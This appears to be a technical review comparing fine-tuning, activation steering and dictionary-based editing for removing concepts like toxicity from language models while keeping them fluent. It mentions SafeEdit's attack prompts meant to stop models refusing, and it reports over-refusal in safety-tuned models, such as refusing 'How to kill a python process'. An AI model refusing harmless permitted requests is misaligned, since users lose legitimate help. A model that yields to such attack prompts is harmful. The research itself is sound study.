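# Removing unwanted concepts from language models without losing fluency: fine-tuning, representation engineering and dictionary-based editing compared

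## What it means to remove a concept and keep a model fluent

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It learns from a very large body of human writing, some of it abusive and some of it false, and it can reproduce both. Concept removal is the attempt to eliminate one concept from a model's output while preserving the rest of its command of language. A concept here can be a topic such as carrots, a manner such as rudeness, or a tendency such as making up facts.

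This report compares three families of methods for removing a concept. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the wanted behaviour, which changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Representation engineering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, usually along a single direction that represents the concept. Dictionary-based editing writes each activation as a sum of many concept vectors and deletes or changes only the unwanted terms.

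### From tokens to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step at each layer as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from the layer's attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m$ comes from a small feed-forward network that processes each token on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it should give "Seattle" most of the probability. The model picks a token, appends it to the text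 and repeats the process.

Each layer adds to what came before, so a change to the activation at one layer feeds into every layer above it and, through attention, into later tokens. Editing activations can therefore steer a whole answer, but a clumsy edit can also ruin it.

### Concept directions, and the angles between them

An activation is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept direction is the direction in which that point moves as a text gets, for example, ruder, kinder or more French. The best-known hint that such directions exist came from vectors for single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

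In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use a general version of this idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present: $h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \dots$ They expect this because neural networks consist mostly of linear operations. If a concept lies along a line, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step.

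Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one set of activations from another. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) took ten pairs of opposites for each scale, such as good and bad or great and terrible. They subtracted the negative word's activation from the positive word's and averaged the ten differences. For toxicity, the same method compares activations on toxic and harmless sentences.

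If all these directions were perpendicular, removal would be simple, because deleting one would leave the others unchanged. But in the smaller of the two Llama models that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied, an activation has 3,072 dimensions, which allows at most 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model presumably needs many more concepts than that. A space this large also contains a vast number of *almost* perpendicular directions, and Elhage and colleagues call the use of these superposition. Superposition causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others look slightly active too.

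Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ concepts are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store $m$ concepts so that a linear readout can recover each one. For a fixed $k$, going from a thousand concepts to a million only doubles this bound.

The overlaps that researchers measure are often large and follow meaning, whereas crowding alone would produce small, haphazard ones. When Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, shifted the word "winter" towards "beautiful", the model also rated winter as more kind. In the later study of 32 scales, three underlying dimensions accounted for more than 45% of the variation among the directions in the small Llama model and more than 33% in the large one. If the directions had been perpendicular, three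 dimensions would have accounted for about 9%. Pushing a word along one scale also moved the model's answers on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity of the directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

These experiments moved words back and forth along a scale and deleted nothing, so they don't test removal, but the same geometry applies. *PaCE* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a dictionary-based method, illustrates the problem with an activation that means "red apple". Unless the directions for "red" and "apple" are perpendicular, deleting everything along "red" also removes part of "apple".

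A concept doesn't necessarily have a single direction, though. Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector that writes a concept into an activation from the vector that reads it out, and the two can differ. In their example, the writing vectors for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but both concepts can still be read out perfectly because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other concept's writing vector. Anyone deleting "cat" then has to choose which of its vectors to use. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

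### Removal is not injection in reverse

Much of the research on controlling models concerns concept injection, which aims to make a model write about a given concept, such as carrots, whatever the prompt. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested both injection and removal and found that success at one is a poor guide to success at the other.

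Injecting a concept and removing one also fail in different ways. A method that injects a concept too strongly tends to produce the concept and little else. One edited model in the study repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". A removal score measures only whether the concept is absent, so an empty answer, a refusal, or gibberish with nothing offensive in it would all pass. The score therefore means little unless we also check what the model wrote instead.

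### Two test tasks

A language model that hasn't been detoxified can produce toxic text even from a harmless prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 web sentences in half and had models continue the first half. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 48% of the non-toxic prompts.

The other version uses questions. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to keep a model from refusing. When asked "Where can I sell stolen art pieces?", for example, the model should apologize, decline and explain why. This stretches the word "toxic" considerably, since an answer explaining where to sell stolen art could be entirely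 polite.

The other task is faithfulness. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) prompt a model for a short biography ("Tell me a bio of", followed by a name) and measure the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports. One answer about the baseball player Eric Hacker listed him as the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week.

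That example shows why faithfulness is an unusual target for concept removal. Abuse is usually recognizable from the wording, but "Pitcher of the Year" is as ordinary a phrase as "Pitcher of the Week", and only someone who knows the facts can tell which is correct. An edit can help only if the model's activations differ when a statement is doubtful. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes some evidence that they do, from work by Marks and Tegmark in which a simple linear probe separated true from false statements across many topics. Whether deleting a direction makes a model invent less is a separate question that is harder to answer.

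### Measuring what went and what stayed

Nearly everyone measures toxicity with a classifier, a second model that scores text. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective API, a commercial tool that counts a comment as toxic if its rudeness or lack of respect would probably drive others out of the conversation. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. Such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". They may also be less accurate on machine-generated text. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.83 with the researchers' own judgments of web documents, but only at 0.65 for text from GPT-2. Wang and colleagues trained their own safety classifier for SafeEdit, which was about 97% accurate, because existing ones performed poorly on their data.

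Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is, whether or not it is true or relevant. The three common measures of fluency measure different things.

**Perplexity** expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. Suppose a text has three tokens, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of 64 is 4, and so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Low values are supposed to be good, but a text that repeats itself is also easy to predict, and Macocco and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and judged fluency.

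**N-gram fluency** measures only repetition. Meng and colleagues count the pairs and triples of adjacent words and compute the entropy of each set of counts, $-\sum_k f(k)\log_2 f(k)$, where $f(k)$ is the share of all pairs (or triples) that are of kind $k$. The score is a weighted average of the two entropies, and triples get twice the weight of pairs in the version in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025). A text that repeats a single word has only one kind of pair and one kind of triple, so it scores 0. A text of 100 words with no repeated pair scores about 6.6.

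That last figure depends on the length of the text. Its maximum is about 9.0 at 512 words, so scores from studies with longer and shorter answers are not comparable. It also measures variety, which is not the same as good prose. Meng and colleagues compared two ways of inserting new facts into a model (injection, not removal). The n-gram scores were almost identical, but their fifteen volunteers found the text from one method less fluent. *See the Unseen* (2024) notes that the measure is not fluency in the usual sense, but later work, such as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), still uses it.

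**A language model acting as judge** grades the text. Macocco and colleagues had a model with 32 billion parameters rate fluency as 0, 1 or 2, told it to ignore relevance and informativeness, and compared its ratings with those of humans. Agreement was 0.62 for fluency and 0.86 for toxicity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is probably the best of the three measures and the one that takes the most compute.

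A model can remain fluent but lose general ability, which is its performance on tasks unrelated to the removed concept. The usual test of general ability is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, where random guessing among the four options scores 25%. MMLU mostly tests whether a model can recognise the right fact, so a model could keep its score and still write badly.

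Instruction following is also separate from fluency. When Macocco and colleagues prompted models to "Narrate a conflict", one continuation was in good English but had nothing to do with the request. It described a sport that suits pairs or groups and requires roller blades.

### Prompting as the baseline

The easiest way to remove a concept is to prompt the model to avoid it. Prompting puts an instruction before the user's text, such as "Complete the text, but refrain from saying anything harmful", one of ten that Macocco and colleagues used. It leaves the weights and the computation unchanged, and it affects the activations only as any other input would. There is little reason to use a method that intervenes inside the network unless it works better than prompting.

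Instructing a model to avoid a concept also has side effects. Luo and colleagues gave Llama 2 models a list of unwanted concepts and told them to avoid anything related to those concepts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, perplexity improved from 3.51 to 3.04, but the MMLU score fell from 43.4% to 15.4%. Guessing would yield 25%, so the model was probably refusing questions or answering in an unusable form, and the low score doesn't show that it lost the knowledge. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 54.9% to 52.1%. Judged by perplexity alone, the instruction would have seemed harmless in both models.

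### Trade-off curves and dominance

Most methods that edit activations have an adjustable edit strength, which sets how far each activation moves. As the strength rises, the concept fades, and at some point the text starts to become incoherent. Plotting removal against fluency (or MMLU), with one point per setting, gives the method's trade-off curve. One method dominates another if it keeps at least as much fluency at every level of removal, and more at some level. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much removal the user needs.

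Many published comparisons report only one setting per method, which gives a single point instead of a curve. Sometimes that is enough to rank two settings. Wang and colleagues tested weight-changing methods on a Llama 2 chat model, using attacks that differed from the one used for the edit. The unedited model gave safe answers 43.5% of the time and had an n-gram fluency of 6.66.

| Method | Safe answers | N-gram fluency |
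|---|---|---|
| FT-L, a form of fine-tuning | 74.0% | 6.44 |
| MEND, an older editing method | 62.5% | 5.80 |
| DINM, Wang and colleagues' own method | 86.7% | 5.28 |

FT-L beats MEND on both safety and fluency. Neither FT-L nor DINM is better on both, since DINM is safer but scores lower on fluency. If FT-L had been applied more aggressively, it might have matched DINM's results or done worse. The size of DINM's fluency loss is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues measured fluency on answers to malicious prompts. A successful edit makes the model refuse those prompts, and refusals can be short. A forty-word answer scores at most about 5.3 even if it never repeats a pair of words, so some of the apparent damage may come from shorter answers.

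## Fine-tuning a model for each concept to be removed

Fine-tuning continues the training that produced the model. The model predicts each token of a training text, and after each batch of texts the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make those texts more probable. To remove a concept, a developer therefore has to supply text that shows what the model should write instead.

### Training on clean answers

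In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts that tend to bring out the concept and pairs each with a clean answer. For the first half of an abusive sentence, that could be a civil ending. For a harmful question, it is usually a refusal. Training then lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

averaged over all examples. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the clean answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives it with its current weights $\theta$. Divided by $n$, this is the exponent in the perplexity formula, so supervised training makes clean answers less surprising to the model. The loss has no term for toxicity. Toxic answers become rarer only because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and the clean ones now take a larger share.

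Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, used a typical mixture of 20,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals that GPT-4o wrote. The refusals made up only about 5% of the data, but the two larger of their three models then refused more than 90% of toxic prompts.

### Training on pairs of answers

Unlike supervised training, preference optimisation shows the model the answer to avoid. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), needs no separate reward model.

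The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and trains the other copy to lower

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(d_w - d_l)\big), \qquad d_w = \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

averaged over the pairs, where $d_l$ is the same difference for the worse answer. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The differences $d_w$ and $d_l$ are called log-ratios, and each measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began.

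Take $\beta = 0.1$. Both log-ratios start at 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the log-ratio later rises to 2 for the good answer, making it about 7.4 times as probable as before, and falls to −3 for the bad one, making it about a twentieth as probable. The difference is 5, so $\sigma(0.1 \times 5)$ is 0.622 and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The pair's gradient is also smaller, because DPO scales it by how wrongly the model still ranks the pair. When Rafailov and colleagues left out that scaling, the model's text could degenerate.

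$\beta$ controls how far the model drifts from the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same two log-ratios would give a loss of only 0.079, so moving further from the reference could reduce it only slightly. But the loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. With the original $\beta$, values of −1 and −6 would also give 0.474, although the good answer would then be less probable than before training. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model writes good answers more often.

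### Editing a few weights

Knowledge editing tries to find the weights responsible for a behaviour and change only those. Researchers developed most such methods to correct single facts, and *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) notes that the methods don't carry over directly to toxicity, which is a broad class of behaviour. DINM, which Wang and colleagues built for detoxification, compares the activations that safe and unsafe text produce, uses the difference to pick a layer, and updates weights there. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which has 32 layers, it picked layer 29 in 1,147 of 1,350 test cases and layer 30 or 32 in the rest.

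This kind of edit can start from a single example, so it needs far less data than the other two methods. The earlier comparison suggests that it makes the model less fluent, though how much is uncertain.

### LoRA

Supervised training and DPO can both change every weight in the model, or they can use low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix $W$ and add the product of two thin matrices:

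$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable weights as $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$, which here is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or one for every 256 in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before.

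However, $BA$ can change the matrix's output only along the eight directions given by the columns of $B$, whatever the input. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task requires only a few such directions, and in their tests on GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough.

For some years it was unclear how much worse LoRA performed than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning, reports that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. LoRA needed a learning rate about ten times as high and adapters on all layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention weights. The training data covered instruction following and reasoning, so this isn't direct evidence about concept removal, but a removal set of 21,000 examples is small by the study's standards.

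### What one removal costs

A common complaint about fine-tuning is that it takes a lot of resources for every new task. A developer needs data, computing power, memory and testing for each concept to be removed.

LoRA reduces the computing by about a third. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes $N^2$ multiplications per token to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and another $N^2$ to work out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces only the last $N^2$ with a much smaller $6Nr$, for a total of $2N^2 + 6Nr$. In the example above, that is 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

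The saving in memory is larger. The usual training algorithm stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight it trains, but with LoRA it stores them only for the adapter's weights. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each adapter took 35 megabytes, so one copy of the model and a hundred adapters would fit in about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

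If the 21,000 examples of Lu and colleagues average 200 tokens and training passes over them three times, the total is 12.6 million tokens. The table applies 2026 prices from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers LoRA training, and from the *Models & Pricing* list of a rival provider, Prime Intellect.

| Model | Provider | Price per million training tokens | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
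| Qwen3-8B | Thinking Machines | $0.44 | about $6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Prime Intellect | $0.60 | about $8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Thinking Machines | $1.46 | about $18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Prime Intellect | $4.00 | about $50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion weights) | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | about $400 |

Full fine-tuning of a small model costs little more than LoRA. *Lamini vs Together AI Fine-tuning Pricing*, on the price-comparison site Costbench, lists Together AI's prices as $0.48 per million tokens for LoRA and $0.54 for full fine-tuning, a difference of less than a dollar for this run. The gap is probably much wider for the largest models. Fireworks AI offers LoRA on shared machines but requires dedicated ones for full fine-tuning, and its price list starts at $8 per GPU-hour for customers who write their own training loop.

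Labour costs far more than any of this. Costbench estimates that preparing a dataset takes $3,000 to $8,000 of labour. This figure is rough, but it is hundreds of times the price of training a small model. The labour probably costs more for faithfulness than for toxicity, because someone has to check the facts.

Developers also have to test the model after each round of training, even with adapters that take little compute, because one round can undo another. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, made two models substantially less safe, although the problems contained nothing harmful. A developer who removes toxicity and then trains the model not to make things up should therefore test for toxicity again.

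The complaint about fine-tuning a model for each concept is therefore out of date on computing, at least for small and medium models, but it still holds for data and testing. Other methods share those two needs, since finding a concept direction takes examples and an edited model has to be tested.

### How training can damage a model's language

Forgetting is the best-studied kind of damage. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to train Qwen 2.5 models, each on 1,000 examples of a single narrow task, such as writing headlines or simplifying text. The average score on six tests of general ability fell by 15.4 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 20.9 points and ended up scoring slightly lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter model had before fine-tuning.

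These tasks taught a new skill without removing anything, and they are a harsh test because the training data contained only one kind of request. The mixture used by Lu and colleagues is about 95% ordinary instructions, which should protect the model much better. Still, the result shows that a small adapter can do considerable harm, since merging it adds $BA$ to $W$ and changes every entry.

LoRA may even cause more forgetting than full fine-tuning. It did in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), another study of adding knowledge, which trained models on clinical guidelines. The gap was widest on IFEval, a test of instruction following, where LoRA lowered scores by 11.1 points in one version of the experiment and 14.1 in the other. Earlier work found the opposite, so the choice between the two methods probably matters less than the data and settings.

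A second kind of damage comes from imitating the style of the target answers. The supervised loss covers every token, so it also trains the model to match their length, tone and stock phrases. A model trained on a thousand refusals by GPT-4o learns both to refuse and to sound like GPT-4o when it does. Removing the concept doesn't require copying this style, since many other answers without the concept would have worked as well.

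The third kind, over-refusal, is specific to removal. After training, Lu and colleagues' models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that look toxic, such as "How to kill a python process". During training, one model temporarily gave a probability of about 10% to refusing a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

Lu and colleagues trace this to similarity between prompts. Training on one prompt also changes the answer to another if both would move the weights in nearly the same direction. Toxic prompts and their harmless look-alikes remained very similar in this sense throughout training. The problem is much like the one with "red" and "apple", except that here the overlap is between changes to the weights. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives a compatible explanation in terms of wording. Harmful training prompts also contain harmless phrases, and the model learns to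 treat those as cues for refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes the question as still poorly understood, since over-refusal appears even when every training label is correct.

One way to reduce needless refusals is to train the model on helpful answers to harmless prompts that look toxic. Lu and colleagues instead add a stage before safety training that pushes the activations for toxic prompts and these look-alikes apart. They report fewer needless refusals with little loss of safety. However, one of their five over-refusal tests uses the same 250 look-alikes they trained on, so the other four are better evidence. Both methods require another set of examples for each concept.

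### Limiting the damage

The most direct safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. The second term, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities. If the original gave two tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.37. DPO has this penalty built in, because its loss derives from an objective that subtracts the same kind of term. With LoRA the penalty needs no second copy of the model in memory, since switching the adapter off restores the original.

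The other common safeguard is replay, which mixes in general text similar to the model's original training data. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Riemer and colleagues used a public collection of web pages instead. The table shows average changes in points across their four model sizes. The score for the new task measures how closely an answer resembles the reference answer.

| Training | General ability | New task |
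|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | −15.4 | +2.5 |
| With one general text per example | −5.4 | +2.4 |
| With drift penalty, β = 0.001 | −8.4 | +2.7 |
| With drift penalty, β = 0.01 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| With drift penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| With general text and β = 0.001 | −2.8 | +2.6 |

This is a trade-off curve in which a larger $\beta$ means a weaker edit. A comparison that includes a single fine-tuned model with no drift penalty may therefore show fine-tuning at its worst. Replay isn't always so effective. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, making half the training data general web text improved retention by only half a point over plain full fine-tuning. Replay also takes more computation, and adding one general text per example roughly doubles it.

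A model can also write its own replay text. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) this worked about as well as real data, but Riemer and colleagues found the generated text too uniform to help much. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined real and generated text, which was possible because the original post-training data was public. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) proposes a method that needs no replay text and adjusts only the size of the training steps.

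Drift seems to explain a good deal of forgetting, but studies disagree on how much. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. A curve based only on the KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between the two was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation.

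In a toy experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. Supervised training on an arbitrary choice among the correct answers caused heavy forgetting. When they chose the correct answers closest to the network's existing predictions, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. For concept removal, this suggests sampling several answers from the model itself and keeping the clean ones, instead of having another model write them. This should also reduce imitation of another model's style.

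### Running the trained model

After training, the developer can compute $W + BA$ and store the result in place of $W$. The merged model has the same size and structure as the original, so it does no extra work per token. Older adapters, which insert additional layers, slowed GPT-2 by 21% to 30% in tests by Hu and colleagues when it processed one short text at a time. Editing activations can slow a model even more. With the dictionary-based method of Luo and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model took 0.119 seconds per token, compared with 0.041 without editing.

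Each merged version of a model is a full copy that needs its own memory, which is a drawback for anyone who serves many versions. Together AI bills for a dedicated machine by the minute on top of training, and Costbench puts the machine at $4,700 a month. Unmerged adapters can share one server and one copy of the original weights, though each token then takes a little extra computation. Merging therefore makes most sense for a concept that should be removed for every user.

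## Editing activations with one concept direction or with a dictionary

Unlike fine-tuning, activation editing happens every time the model runs. A developer adds a small piece of code after one or more layers to replace the activation $h$ with an edited version $h'$ before the next layer runs. The developer must decide which direction represents the concept and how far to move the activation along it.

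### Finding a concept direction

Researchers usually pair texts that have the concept with texts that lack it, and record one activation per text, often the last token's. Let $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ be the activations for the texts in pair $i$ with and without the concept, respectively. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compare the common ways of turning these activations into a direction $v$.

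The simplest is the difference of means:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

Activation Addition computes the concept direction from a single pair, and Contrastive Activation Addition computes it from many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reviews the alternatives and still uses the difference of means.

Researchers can apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences $h_i^+ - h_i^-$ to find the direction along which these differences vary most. They can also train a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. Logistic regression, for example, estimates the probability that the concept is present as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, and its weights $w$ serve as the direction.

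Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the vector $v$ that minimises the average of $\lVert h^+ - h^- - v\rVert^2$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are paired activations with and without the concept. Adding it to the activations without the concept brings them as close to their partners, on average, as a single vector can. This follows because the mean of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest mean squared distance to them. The theorem concerns distances between activations, so it doesn't guarantee the best effect on the text.

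PCA can fail even in the ideal case where every pair of activations differs by exactly the same vector $v$. The difference of means returns $v$, but PCA normally subtracts the average difference first, which leaves nothing to analyse. *EasySteer* (2025) describes a variant that measures both activations in a pair from their midpoint. Each pair then contributes $v/2$ and $-v/2$, and PCA finds the right line. PCA still can't tell $v$ from $-v$, so *EasySteer* flips the result if texts with the concept score lower along it than texts without. If the sign were wrong, subtracting the vector would add the concept instead of removing it.

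Im and Li steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model towards and away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth. In multiple-choice tests of steering away (concept removal), the difference of means worked best for all seven behaviours. For refusal, it cut the average probability of the answer showing the behaviour to 23%, compared with 49% for classifier weights and 63% for PCA.

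Some of this gap may come from the length of the vectors. The difference of means has a natural length, but Im and Li scaled the PCA vector to length 1 and the classifier vector to the spread of activations along it, then tried multipliers no larger than 3. In their plots for one behaviour, the classifier vector pointed roughly the same way as the difference of means but was much shorter. The PCA vector had a more basic problem in those plots, because it was nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the two groups differed. The advantage of the difference of means was also less clear in free-form answers, where the classifier vector produced the largest difference between adding and subtracting for three of the seven behaviours.

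None of these procedures can separate the concept from whatever else differs between the two sets of examples. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested this with grammatical number. In their training data, 95% of the plural subjects had a relative clause ("that the father visits"), compared with 5% of the singular ones. A difference-of-means direction from GPT-2 captured this difference in sentence structure and almost nothing about number. It classified 93.3% of new examples correctly when the same pattern held, 50.0% when it was absent and 6.0% when it was reversed.

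The effect was milder for toxicity. The researchers took 65% of the training statements from one target group, LGBTQ people, and spread the rest over seven other groups. For Ministral-3B, a small model from Mistral, accuracy fell from 78.3% on that mixture to an average of 69.4% on mixtures dominated by another group. Their method learns one direction shared by all groups plus a perpendicular correction for each. The shared direction alone scored 87.2% on the original mixture and 79.0% on the others.

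However, methods that recognized a concept better didn't always control it better. On GPT-2, the difference of means shifted the relative probabilities of toxic and harmless statements more than the new method did, even though it was less accurate on most mixtures. These interventions pushed in both directions, so they combine removing the concept with injecting it.

### Subtraction and projection

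Once a direction is available, vector subtraction removes a fixed multiple of it:

$$h' = h - c\,v$$

The edit strength $c$ is the same for every text. Orthogonal projection instead removes exactly as much as the activation contains along the direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\, v$$

Here $h \cdot v$ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. After projection $h' \cdot v = 0$, so $h'$ has no component along $v$, and the developer doesn't have to choose an edit strength. To remove several directions, the developer must first convert them into perpendicular vectors of length 1, then project out each in turn. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) uses Gram-Schmidt, the standard procedure for this conversion.

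To see the difference in the red apple example, suppose activations have only two dimensions, with red = (1, 0) and apple = (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The activation for "red apple" is their sum, (1.6, 0.8), and we want to remove red and keep apple.

Projection deletes the first entry and leaves (0, 0.8). This is apple minus 0.6 red, so part of apple is gone too. Subtraction leaves $(1.6 - c, 0.8)$, which equals apple only when $c$ is 1. At a strength of 0.5, half of red remains, and at 2 the result is apple minus red.

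A strength that works for this text is wrong for others:

| Activation | Contents | Subtraction, c = 1 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | apple | apple − red | apple − 0.6 red |
| (1.6, 0.8) | red + apple | apple | apple − 0.6 red |
| (2.6, 0.8) | 2 red + apple | red + apple | apple − 0.6 red |

Subtraction damages text that doesn't contain the concept and removes too little from text that contains a lot of it. Projection removes the concept consistently, but it damages the apple concept equally in every row, including the row with no red to remove.

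A vector that corrects some examples can push others too far. When Im and Li added the difference of means to examples where the model already favoured the desired answer, the probability of that answer fell for all seven behaviours, by between 7 and 53 percentage points.

The choice of direction also affects how much of the concept projection removes. Projecting out the difference of means, which *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) calls mean projection, makes the averages of the two groups identical. Projecting out a classifier's weights may not make them identical. For example, if the averages differ by (1, 1) and the weights point along (1, 0), the averages still differ by (0, 1) afterwards. Shauli Ravfogel, who developed a method that repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out its weights, wrote on the forum LessWrong that its developers were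 also surprised by a related finding, that removing the direction a classifier relies on most doesn't necessarily leave a space free of the concept.

Even perpendicular directions can interfere with each other. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting one of two perpendicular directions that both affect refusal also weakened the other in later layers. Being perpendicular prevents interference only at the layer where the edit is made, because later layers mix the directions again.

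### Decomposing an activation into named concepts

If projection damages "apple" because the calculation leaves that concept out, a natural remedy is to include it. Luo and colleagues' Parsimonious Concept Engineering (PaCE) does this for thousands of concepts at once.

To build the dictionary, they took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each. One for "loyal" begins "You stand by your best friend during a difficult time". They also gave GPT-4 related facts from Wikipedia to make the scenarios more varied. This produced more than 1.2 million sentences.

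PaCE uses a template to prompt the model to consider the concept in each scenario, and records the last token's activation. It subtracts activations for scenarios about other concepts, scales the differences to length 1 and takes their first principal component as the concept's dictionary entry. PCA did poorly in Im and Li's comparison, but the component's arbitrary sign doesn't matter here because a concept's coefficient can be negative.

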